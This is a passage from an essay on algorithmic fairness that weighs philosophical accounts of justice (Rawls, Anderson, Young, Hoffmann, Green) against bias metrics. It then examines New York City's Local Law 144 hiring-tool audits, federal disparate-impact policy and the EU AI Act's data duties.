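Narayanan acknowledges that the campaign against algorithmic discrimination has led to some real repairs. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, Amazon scrapped a résumé screener biased against women, and British police altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He says none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action. But he finds few such cases. In most of the others, the disparity was a symptom of a broken institution, or people had no way to contest a decision, or the remedy depended on a political question about how much a company owes the victims of past injustice.

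He therefore thinks it is a category error to look for fairness in an algorithm's statistics, because fairness belongs to the whole way an institution makes decisions, including its staff and the people it decides about. His best evidence comes from Kentucky, where introducing risk scores helped white defendants more than Black ones. Megan Stevenson found that judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail practices more than judges elsewhere, while release rates rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants in the same county. She also found that the scores were no more biased than the judges had been.

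Combining the counties produced a gap between the races, much as combining departments produced one between men and women at Berkeley. An auditor who examined only the scores would not find the cause.

The charge of "category error" is still too strong. When the makers of the hospital system changed its target from cost to a mixture of cost and health, most of the measured disparity disappeared without anyone first reforming the hospital. An algorithm's statistics can reveal a serious wrong, but they can't prove that there is none.

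The chapter paired with Narayanan's in the same volume is Margaret Mitchell's "Can We Make Algorithms Fair?" According to Nyholm and colleagues, Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, holds that fair algorithms are a morally important aim but that no system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". She disagrees with Narayanan less than the pairing suggests. In a passage Shea quotes, she writes that fairness "can only be manifested within contexts", and both think that judging an algorithm fair requires knowing how people use it. Mitchell keeps fairer algorithms as a goal, whereas Narayanan would rather ask how to design what he calls "algorithmic bureaucracies".

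Narayanan divides officials' work into setting goals, making policies and deciding individual cases. Machine learning needs a stated goal from the start, but officials rarely have one. He draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators find out how much they value freedom or security only by choosing between actual policies. Narayanan suggests that officials might therefore have to discuss goals while the model is being built, when they can see which people each version would select. For individual cases, he imagines software that could explain its decisions, handle simple appeals and pass unfamiliar cases to a person. In August 2025 he thought such systems were a long way off, partly because language models could sound as if they understood a policy when they didn't.

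Narayanan also wants institutions to compare the cost of better predictions with the cost of helping more people. Juan Carlos Perdomo has shown that, under certain conditions, a welfare programme does more good by expanding than by identifying the neediest more precisely. The hospital that misses 200 sick patients might have the same choice. It could pay for a more accurate model, or spend the money on more places and a nurse to review requests from patients the system did not select.

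## Asking what the system does in an unequal society

Suppose half the patients in one group end up in the emergency ward, compared with a fifth of those in another. If the hospital pays for more nursing places, it will reach more of its sick patients, but this will not explain or remove the difference between the groups. Perhaps people in the first group live in damp flats and can't take time off to see a doctor. Judging the hospital's system against that background requires an account of fairness that covers more than the decision itself. Several critics of bias metrics have looked for one in political philosophy.

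### Rawls, luck and standing as equals

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asks which principles people would agree on if nobody could use a stronger position to get a better deal. As *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, these principles apply to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social institutions. Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and ambition have the same prospects, whatever family they come from. A ban on discrimination does not achieve this, because a poor child may never get the schooling she would need to compete. The difference principle then allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the people who have least. Surgeons may earn more than porters, for example, if the higher pay attracts good surgeons and porters are better off as a result.

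Luck egalitarians think justice requires compensating people for bad luck but not for bad choices. They distinguish brute luck, such as being born with a weak heart, from option luck, the outcome of a risk someone chose to take. A person born with a weak heart therefore has a claim to help, but a gambler who loses does not. On this view, a smoker's claim to help depends heavily on whether smoking is a free choice.

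Elizabeth Anderson objected in 1999 that luck egalitarians abandon people who make mistakes. Their view would allow a hospital to turn away an injured driver because he had caused the crash. She also thinks they insult the people they do help by helping them on the grounds that they are inferior. For Anderson, the point of equality is to end relationships in which some people dominate or look down on others. Under this view, known as relational equality, the hospital would treat the driver even if he had caused the crash.

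These theories can disagree about patients whom a bias metric treats alike. Suppose two people each have a 70% risk of an emergency admission, one because of an inherited disease and the other because he smokes. A luck egalitarian might give the last nursing place to the first, whereas Anderson would not rank them by fault. A follower of Rawls would ask which health care system leaves the worst off in the best position, which might not settle which patient gets the place. An audit that compares error rates by race can't show which of these policies the hospital follows.

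### Giovanola and Tiribelli's account

Giovanola and Tiribelli object to treating fairness as the absence of bias. They keep both of Rawls's principles and add the philosopher Rainer Forst's "right to justification", under which a relationship should exist only if it can be adequately justified to the people in it. Forst regards this as a question of power because it concerns who decides what.

All three requirements rest on respect. Everyone has a claim to one kind of respect simply as a person, regardless of talent or conduct. Giovanola and Tiribelli think people also have a claim to respect as particular individuals, with their own attachments, plans and difficulties. A hospital that treats everyone alike may show the first kind of respect and still ignore a difference that matters greatly to one patient.

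Suppose the hospital offers nursing to 300 sick patients in each of two groups, with the same error rates for both. In one group 280 patients accept, but in the other only 180 do, because the nurse visits during working hours and the enrolment form is online. No metric based on the system's predictions will show this difference. Under fair equality of opportunity, as Giovanola and Tiribelli understand it, patients are entitled to a real chance of using the service, so the hospital would have to arrange evening visits or help with the form. Under the difference principle, it would also have to give particular attention to the least advantaged patients when designing the programme.

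Giovanola and Tiribelli want the system to use traits such as age, gender and race to find people who may need this kind of support. But the system should generally wait for the patient to ask. An elderly woman may need help with an online form, or she may resent the assumption that she does.

The right to justification would also require the hospital to tell each patient what information it used, what profile it assigned to them and how that profile led to the decision. Patients could then correct the profile or contest the result. Developers would not have to publish their code. Policymakers would have to support patients who contest a decision, and prohibit a system when nobody can answer a patient's request for justification. A hospital might therefore have to give up a model that predicted illness better than its doctors did.

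Waiting for patients to ask for help is a weak point, since those who ask are often the people with the most time and confidence. Giovanola and Tiribelli also let the system offer help when it has "properly recognised" a need, but this brings back the guesswork they wanted to avoid. They are also wrong to suggest that developers equalize results between groups by deleting race and gender from the data, since nobody can compare the groups without that information.

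An auditor could still check much of what the account requires by counting. The hospital can record how many patients in each group take up a place, receive a reason or win an appeal, but the quality of the reasons is harder to measure.

### Habits taken from discrimination law

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that researchers who fight algorithmic bias have repeated three mistakes of American anti-discrimination law.

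Hoffmann draws on Alan David Freeman, who argued in 1978 that the US Supreme Court had come to require victims of discrimination to identify a blameworthy perpetrator and trace a particular harm to that person's conduct. Bad housing and poor schools have no single perpetrator, so the law did not cover them. Hoffmann thinks that researchers now look for "bad data" or a "bad algorithm" to blame in the same way. Even training courses on unconscious bias treat prejudice as something that enters people from outside, although institutions and their staff sustain it every day.

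A narrow search for causes can be useful. Researchers traced the disparity in the hospital system that predicted cost to one target variable, so the system's makers could repair it. But the repair did not address why Black patients were sicker, and an auditor who stops there will never examine those reasons.

Anti-discrimination thinking also tends to consider one kind of disadvantage at a time. Kimberlé Crenshaw showed that Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men or white women, who each had an advantage that Black women lacked. Auditors can respond by testing more combinations of traits, but if they look only for disadvantage, they do not examine who benefits. Hoffmann welcomes the additional testing as an improvement but says it misses most of Crenshaw's point, which was also about how institutions create and rank categories such as race and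 gender.

Equal error rates can also have unequal consequences. Suppose a welfare agency wrongly accuses 100 people in a richer district and 100 in a poorer one of owing it money. In the richer district, 80 have the time and money to clear their names, compared with 20 in the poorer one. The false positive rates may be identical, but four times as many innocent people in the poorer district still have to pay.

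Hoffmann also objects that most work on fairness deals with rights, opportunities and money. A building without a ramp excludes people who use wheelchairs, whatever rights they have on paper, because its designers took one kind of body as normal. Software can set such norms too. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) discusses automated scoring that treats mainstream American English as correct and African American language as ungrammatical. A developer could add points to the scores of pupils who use African American language until the group averages matched, but the software would still teach those pupils that the way their families speak is wrong.

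Hoffmann writes only about the United States, and she does not think these limits are impossible to overcome. She also accepts that a focus on rights and resources can do oppressed people some good. Her proposals are much less definite than her criticisms. She asks researchers to examine institutions, advantage as well as disadvantage, and the social norms that technology reinforces, but she does not explain how an auditor would know when they had examined these enough.

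### A perfect score in an unequal court

Green calls the usual approach to algorithmic fairness "formal" because it examines a decision in isolation from what comes before and after it. His "substantive" alternative also considers whether a social hierarchy produced the differences between people and whether the decision will reinforce that hierarchy.

Green's main example is a pretrial risk score that never makes a mistake. With the base rates in ProPublica's data, such a score would flag 510 of every 1,000 Black defendants and 390 of every 1,000 white ones. It would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity. A court that detained everyone flagged would still jail 120 more Black defendants than white ones per 1,000. Green attributes the difference in risk to past and present discrimination, not only to how police make arrests. In his view, the court would be punishing Black communities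 for conditions that others had imposed on them.

He proposes two kinds of reform. The relational response, as he calls it, reduces the difference in risk before anyone reaches court, for example through better access to education, welfare and housing, or by decriminalising behaviour that lawmakers criminalised to control minorities. The structural response reduces the harm a high score causes the defendant. For example, a court could detain fewer people or offer defendants practical support.

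The structural response can make a large difference without improving a bias metric. Suppose the court decides to detain only one in ten of the people it flags, chosen without regard to race. It would then jail 51 of every 1,000 Black defendants and 39 of every 1,000 white defendants. The ratio would still be 1.3, but the gap would fall from 120 people per 1,000 to 12, and hundreds more of every 1,000 defendants in each group would go home.

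Green reports that several American jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not rise. He also cites research finding that detention reduced crime in the short term but made defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect on crime. This is encouraging evidence that courts could safely release people accused of minor offences. It is weaker evidence for releasing defendants accused of serious violence, where a mistaken release would also do more harm.

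Algorithms have a supporting role in these reforms. Several states use them to help clear old criminal records, and a court could use risk scores to decide who gets help. For other reforms, Green expects software to be unnecessary or harmful.

Green says that his approach offers an "escape" from the impossibility theorem, but it does so only if the reforms succeed. If base rates became equal, the theorem would no longer rule out meeting the competing metrics together, and if high scores harmed nobody, the conflict between the metrics would matter much less. Reforms such as better schools take time, and a judge deciding now whether to detain someone still needs a threshold. Green accepts that many reforms will not be achievable soon, and says each would be worth having on its own.

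### Injustice without a wrongdoer

Green borrows part of his idea of hierarchy from Iris Marion Young, whose account of structural injustice explains how people can suffer injustice even when nobody sets out to wrong them. Suppose patients from a poor district miss 30% of their clinic appointments, compared with 10% elsewhere, because their buses run once an hour, their employers don't pay them for time off and the clinic closes at five. A model predicts these rates correctly, so the clinic books two patients into each slot where the risk is 30%. If absences are independent, both patients turn up 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and one has to wait.

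The bus company, the employers and the clinic each have ordinary reasons for what they do. Together they worsen care for people who already struggle to see a doctor. An auditor who compared double-booking rates by district would find a gap, but the model's accuracy would not need correcting. Opening the clinic in the evening might do more good than any change to the model.

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues that research on algorithmic fairness leaves out injustice of this kind. Most metrics come from theories of distributive justice and treat fairness as a matter of dividing material goods, such as jobs, or computational ones, such as accurate predictions, between groups. The clinic could make its predictions equally accurate for both districts without asking why patients in one of them find it so hard to keep appointments. Kasirzadeh takes some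 steps towards an alternative she calls "responsible algorithmic fairness".

If nobody is to blame, it is unclear who has to act. Young argues that everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for changing them. Fehr (2022), in *Feminism, Social Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Ting-An Lin and Po-Hsuan Cameron Chen apply this idea to bias in health care. Young's idea avoids the search for a bad actor that Hoffmann criticizes. But when a clinic, a bus company and several hundred employers share responsibility, each can easily leave it to the others, and an audit of the clinic can bind only the clinic.

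Researchers also use "structural" in a narrower sense. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) applies it to relationships such as links in a network or positions in a ranking. A navigation app that reduces congestion across a city may steer drivers away from certain streets, whose shops then lose customers. An error rate would not show this harm, because nobody received a wrong score. Ferrara argues that developers must examine how opportunities flow through the whole network.

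Ferrara also describes a test for a model that treats groups differently but selects them at the same rate. A hiring model might give women less credit than men for their experience and more for their degrees, so that the two differences cancel out. To detect this, a second model is used to predict each applicant's sex from how much each entry contributed to the decision. If the predictions are better than chance, he concludes that the groups were not treated equally. By that standard, a model that gave every mathematics graduate the same credit could fail too, because more men have the degree.

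Such methods let auditors measure more kinds of unfairness. They do not replace Young's account, because auditors cannot tell from a map of which shops lose customers why poorer shopkeepers had premises on those streets, or who, if anyone, owes them something.

### Whether the fuller accounts are any less vague

Critics who call bias metrics vague should have to meet the standard they apply to the metrics. *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures* (Sahlgren, 2023) provides such a standard by setting out when a metric is "action-guiding", meaning that its user can work out from it what to do. The metric has to track what makes a model unfair and give the same result for identical models. It also needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable results, and a rule for cases where aims conflict. Its user must know that it applies to them and have the data and skills to apply it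 correctly.

Most metrics fail some of these conditions. Equalized odds does not specify which groups to compare or how large a gap is acceptable. Sahlgren concludes that a purely formal metric can guide action only when combined with a substantive conception of fairness. That conclusion supports the critics, but their own accounts don't meet the same conditions very well either.

| | Equalized odds | Giovanola and Tiribelli | Green |
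|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why a disparity is wrong | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies whose situation matters most | No | The least advantaged, and each individual | Groups low in a social hierarchy |
| Sets a line between pass and fail | Only once someone chooses a tolerance | No | No |
| Settles conflicts between aims | No | Only between Rawls's two principles | No |
| Two auditors would probably agree | Yes, once they agree on groups and tolerance | No | No |

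Suppose the hospital can fund either 50 more nursing places in its poorest district or staff to explain decisions and hear appeals. The difference principle may support funding the places, while the right to justification supports funding the staff. Giovanola and Tiribelli put fair equality of opportunity before the difference principle, as Rawls does, but they don't say how the right to justification ranks against either.

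Green admits that his procedure offers general direction rather than precise steps. The first step is to ask whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, the ordinary metrics are appropriate. He expects many defenders of those metrics to answer no even about pretrial detention, where he thinks the answer is plainly yes, so the procedure is least helpful in the most disputed cases.

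Sahlgren's *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* discusses the charge that fairness metrics, like ideal theories of justice, are of little use where injustice is already widespread. If the charge is right, it also threatens an account that borrows its principles from Rawls's ideal theory. Knowing what opportunities people would have in a just society doesn't settle what a hospital in an unjust society should do first.

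Even so, the vagueness of the fuller accounts is less damaging than the lack of an explanation for a metric. An institution can turn "respect the right to justification" into a rule that every refused patient gets a written reason within ten days and can ask a nurse to review it. An auditor can check that rule, and anyone can see what it is for. Someone given only a ratio of 0.75 can't work out what wrong it is supposed to represent.

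### Who chooses, and what is left of fairness

Narayanan would leave the choice between these accounts to democratic politics. Green agrees, and would extend democratic control beyond the choice of metric to whether a government uses an algorithm at all. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant voice in deciding whether a hierarchy exists, because he thinks they are generally better at recognising one. Naudts (2024) draws on Young's model of inclusive democracy to propose procedures that let people express their needs and experiences and have others take them seriously.

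Making the choice democratically is better than leaving it to a vendor, but democracy can mean several things. Amsterdam's government was accountable to voters when it went ahead with Smart Check over the objections of the welfare recipients on its Participation Council. A majority may also be content with a system that burdens a minority, which is one reason to have anti-discrimination law. Members of disadvantaged communities also disagree with each other. In a high-crime neighbourhood, a defendant's family and the victim's family may want different things from the same court.

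Another objection is that the critics have broadened "fairness" to mean the same as "justice". In Rawls's theory, fairness describes the conditions under which people choose principles of justice. Giovanola and Tiribelli make those principles part of fairness. They also apply them to a single algorithm, although Rawls wrote them for the basic structure of society. A hospital can't easily tell whether its nursing programme improves the position of the worst off overall, since a change in taxes or housing might do far more for them.

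If the wider meaning makes every system in an unjust society unfair, an employer who hears that its software is unfair learns nothing about what to change. It would be clearer to tell the employer separately that the software misjudges women, that rejected applicants have no appeal, and that local schools have failed many of the people who applied. The employer can fix the first two problems. It may have some duty to help with the third, but calling the schools' failure a defect in the software would be misleading.

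The narrow meaning also has a drawback, because a company can call its system fair and leave all other concerns to someone else. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the Kenyan workers who were paid little to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI so that ChatGPT would produce less of it. Examining how these workers were treated matters more than deciding whether to call it unfair or unjust.

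### Building principles of justice into a metric

Defenders of measurement can reply that a metric need not be morally empty. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, connects fairness metrics to philosophical theories in order to reveal the moral choices inside them. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) sets out the framework. Its users have to state how much good or harm a decision does to each person, which people have an equal moral claim to that benefit, and what pattern the benefits should follow. On the simplest pattern, equality, a system is fair between groups A and B if

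average benefit to people in A with a given claim = average benefit to people in B with the same claim.

Familiar metrics are special cases. The two groups of 1,000 patients from the earlier example of conflicting metrics illustrate this. In group A, 500 patients fell ill, and the system flagged 400 people, 300 of them correctly. In group B, 200 patients fell ill, and the system flagged 160 people, 120 of them correctly.

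| Who has an equal claim | What counts as the benefit | Group A | Group B | Equivalent metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient | Getting a place | 40% | 16% | Demographic parity |
| Patients who fall ill | Getting a place | 60% | 60% | Equal false negative rates |
| Flagged patients | Turning out to need the place | 75% | 75% | Predictive parity |

This answers the charge of vagueness well. Someone who calls the system unfair because of the first row has to defend the view that healthy patients have as strong a claim to nursing as sick ones, and few people would. The same view might be reasonable if the hospital were giving out a vaccine.

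Nor does the framework force its users to prefer equality. Suppose the hospital can choose between three designs, which reach different shares of the sick patients in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Design 2 | 65% | 60% |
| Design 3 | 80% | 55% |

An egalitarian who cares only about the gap chooses design 1, although both groups would do better under either of the others. Someone following the maximin rule, which is much like the difference principle, chooses design 2 because it does the most for the worse-off group. A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for the worse-off group without ignoring the other. If the hospital counts group B's share twice, the totals for the three designs are 150, 185 and 190, so it chooses design 3. A sufficientarian wants every group to reach a minimum, and would accept design 2 or 3 if the minimum were 55%.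 Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum rates of this kind to prevent levelling down.

A companion paper, *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022), applies these patterns to the conflict between the people affected by a decision and the organisation that makes it. A bank, for instance, could show how much profit it would give up for each improvement in the position of the worse-off group, so that the public could debate that choice directly.

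The framework is the strongest reply to the claim that metrics cannot carry moral content, but it leaves several things out. It works with averages, and a group's average can rise while some of its members lose out. Baumann has found cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness left certain subgroups significantly worse off. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) adds that theories of distributive justice usually concern individuals, so equal group averages are not the equality that egalitarian philosophers mean. Since every real system falls short of the ideal distribution, the paper suggests the more modest use of group metrics to show whether the shortfall affects one group more than another.

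Somebody must also set the figures for how much a place is worth to a sick patient and how much an unnecessary visit harms a healthy one, and the framework does not determine who. It compares only the designs that the hospital has thought of. If nobody proposes an evening clinic or a larger budget, the maximin rule will pick the best of three poor options.

Relationships are harder still to include. An auditor could add five points to a patient's benefit for a proper explanation and ten for a nursing place. The hospital could then make up for refusing explanations by offering more places, and its score might even improve. Under Forst's principle, a patient who gets a place still has a right to know how the hospital makes its decisions.

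## Reading a bias audit that the law requires

A legislature that wants fair hiring software has to turn an idea of fairness into a duty that employers can carry out and inspectors can check. New York City chose a very simple duty. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers may not use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has compared results by race and sex within the past year and the employer has published a summary. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

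### What the city requires

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies which tools the law covers. A tool must produce a "simplified output" about an applicant, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. A computer must have worked out at least part of the formula, so a points system that a manager wrote by hand is exempt. The law also applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

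Two shops could therefore buy the same tool and have different duties. If one gives the score 40% of the weight, and an interview and references 30% each, it needs an audit. If the other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, it doesn't, as long as the score never overrules the rest.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. As in the four-fifths rule, this is the group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For a tool that selects people, the rate is the selection rate. For a tool that only scores them, the rate is the share of the group that scores above the median applicant, which may be far from the score an employer requires. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of those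 are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The rule does not require auditors to be licensed, and the employer can choose the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

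The employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown.

The law doesn't require anyone to show that the tool predicts how well people do the job, and vendors have seldom shown this in public. In HR Dive, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who found that pooled figures hid disparities in individual positions, suggests testing it by letting a random group of applicants past the tool and seeing how they fare. The city doesn't require this test or an explanation of why the employer wants the trait that the tool measures.

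Applicants are entitled to notice ten business days before an employer uses the tool, but not to an appeal. They may request another selection process, but the rule expressly does not require the employer to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this request as a right to "opt out".

### No result counts as failing

One of the city's examples is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". It scores 75% of the Hispanic men above the median, compared with 25% of the Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. The employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

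These ratios can also be unstable. In the example, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander men share the highest rate, but there are only four of them, and three scored above the median. If the fourth had too, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75. An auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but four people out of 168 are just over that limit.

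The law has no pass mark, so readers tend to borrow 0.8 from the four-fifths rule. Watkins and Chen argue that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. A court first has to decide whom to compare. If women complain about the hiring of firefighters for Brooklyn, the comparison could be with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city, and some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. The court also needs a statistical test, and two respected tests can give conflicting results on the same figures.

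Showing a significant gap is only the first step in a disparate-impact case. The court then considers business necessity and less harmful alternatives. In lending, regulators may ask a bank to show that its model is the least discriminatory one that meets its business needs. If the bank finds a less discriminatory one that also meets those needs, it has to adopt it and repeat the analysis. A Local Law 144 audit supplies some of the figures for the first step but no evidence about business necessity or alternatives.

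The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts the candidates who advance or those who are rejected. If a tool advances 96% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.94, which is close to parity. But the same tool rejects 4% of men and 10% of women, so women are two and a half times as likely to be rejected.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In late 2023 Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

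The roughly 95% of employers without a report were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't carry enough weight to count, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The researchers wrote to the employers, and of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

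Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which doesn't quite match.) Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues suggest these clients may have been avoiding a larger expense, since the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The interviews are based on recollection rather than a count, but they are a good reason not to treat the published audits as typical.

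In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Most of the difference from the earlier study could come from counting audits instead of individual ratios. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios were low and these were spread at random across reports, about half of all reports would contain at least one.

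### What the published audits leave out

Three quarters of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used records of real applicants. Another 16% used "test data", which the rule allows when there are too few real records. At least one auditor generated the test scores with a random-number function. Random scores will put about half of any group above the median, regardless of how the tool would treat real people.

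Using real records also poses a problem, because employers may rely on data pooled from several companies. Four employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted reports on HireVue tools, and these reports seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses. For 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify which job the employer used the tool for.

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have. If *x* people have no recorded group, then

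selected ÷ (applicants + *x*) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*).

The city's rule includes an example audit of a résumé screener that can be used to try the formula. It lists 390 Black applicants, of whom the tool selected 170, and 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. White applicants have the highest selection rate, 51.7%, which the table holds constant.

| Assumption about the 250 people | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
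|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| All Black, none selected | 26.6% | 0.51 |
| All Black, all selected | 65.6% | 1.27 |
| 38 of them Black, none selected | 39.7% | 0.77 |

The second and third rows make extreme assumptions. The last row assumes that the 250 have the same racial mix as everyone else, and the ratio can still fall below 0.8. Across the published audits, 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 under extreme assumptions and 28% under the milder one.

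Some audits also contain selection rates that don't match the numbers of applicants in the same table. The city's model audit has an error of this kind. One table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, and a ratio of 0.97. A second table, which divides them by sex, lists 395 applicants, 172 of them selected. The first table's 13 extra applicants can't account for its 32 extra selections. If the second table is right, the ratio is 0.84.

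Companies advertised the results anyway. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

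### Who checks the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law, although an applicant may never learn that a tool was involved. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

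The city agency that enforces Local Law 144 now has more capacity to do so. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, describes a larger budget, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises clients to list their automated hiring tools, though much of the alert is about prices and subscriptions. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but it does not change private employers' duties.

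### Federal policy since 2025

Local Law 144 was meant to work alongside federal law, under which a low ratio might lead to an investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice and other agencies warned in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (April 2024) that existing law applied to automated systems. They listed unrepresentative data, opaque models and careless use as possible sources of unlawful discrimination, none of which requires an intent to discriminate.

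A year later President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order's main argument was that the doctrine presumes discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, and so pushes employers to balance their workforce by race. The Justice Department used the same reasoning in its 2026 opinion against the doctrine, as did the EEOC in its plan to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

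In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states answer that the law forbids only *unjustified* disparities, those that arise when a practice excludes people unnecessarily and a less harmful option exists. They add that a president cannot repeal an act of Congress by executive order. Burrows defends the doctrine on similar grounds. She thinks the central question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

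The states' account describes the legal test more accurately, since an employer with a bad ratio can still win in court. But employers may settle or change their hiring before any court hears their justification, in which case the outcome depends on the ratio alone. Local Law 144 does little to prevent this, because it requires employers to publish the ratio but not the justification.

The city wrote the formula into its own rule, so employers will still have to calculate impact ratios even if the EEOC withdraws its guidelines. They may have less to fear from federal investigators, but applicants can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs is suing Workday, whose software screened him. The judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer under federal anti-discrimination law, according to *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit.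 That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

### Examining data instead of outcomes

The European Union puts the main duty on developers. Article 10 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment tools. Developers must examine those data for biases likely to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.

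| | Local Law 144 | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The employer | The developer |
| What has to be examined | Results by race and sex | Training, validation and test data |
| Required metric | Impact ratio | None |
| Publication of the findings | On the employer's website | Not required |
| Status | In force since July 2023 | Postponed |

The requirement to record assumptions could catch faults that an impact ratio misses. The developers of the hospital system that predicted cost would have had to record that they were using cost as a proxy for medical need, and a regulator could have challenged that assumption. But the phrase "appropriate measures" gives developers wide discretion, and job applicants won't see the result.

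Article 10 was due to apply to hiring tools from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest. Ragnedda and Ruiu reported this August that a political agreement had postponed the high-risk duties while standards and guidance are completed. One of the draft standards, prEN 18283, covers managing bias. A developer who follows an officially recognised standard can presume compliance with the corresponding legal requirement, so the people who draft the standards may in practice decide how much checking is enough.

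### The power test

Ragnedda and Ruiu fear that audits can lead to "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, an auditor checks the resulting system against technical metrics, and the audit then makes that choice seem authoritative to the public. They want a "power test" of four questions, beginning with who defined the problem and chose the proxy.

The second concerns control. An audit should disclose who owns the data and the model, and whether a public body could change vendors without losing essential services. The third concerns who benefits and who bears the errors, along with other burdens that an error rate doesn't measure. Suppose 2,400 people apply for a job and each spends 25 minutes on an employer's assessment games. If a recruiter would have spent five minutes on each application, the games save the employer 200 hours but take up 1,000 hours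 of the applicants' time.

The last question is whether people can contest a decision, which means getting the relevant information, reaching a human with the authority to change the result, and receiving a timely remedy. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to influence a system's aims before anyone uses it. They would add all this to existing impact assessments and purchasing rules instead of creating a new regulator.

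Much of the test requires only documents that an institution either has or lacks. What should happen when the answers are bad is less clear. A company could complete the test by truthfully reporting that its vendor chose the target, that the company keeps all the savings, and that nobody can appeal.

### The case for a narrow duty

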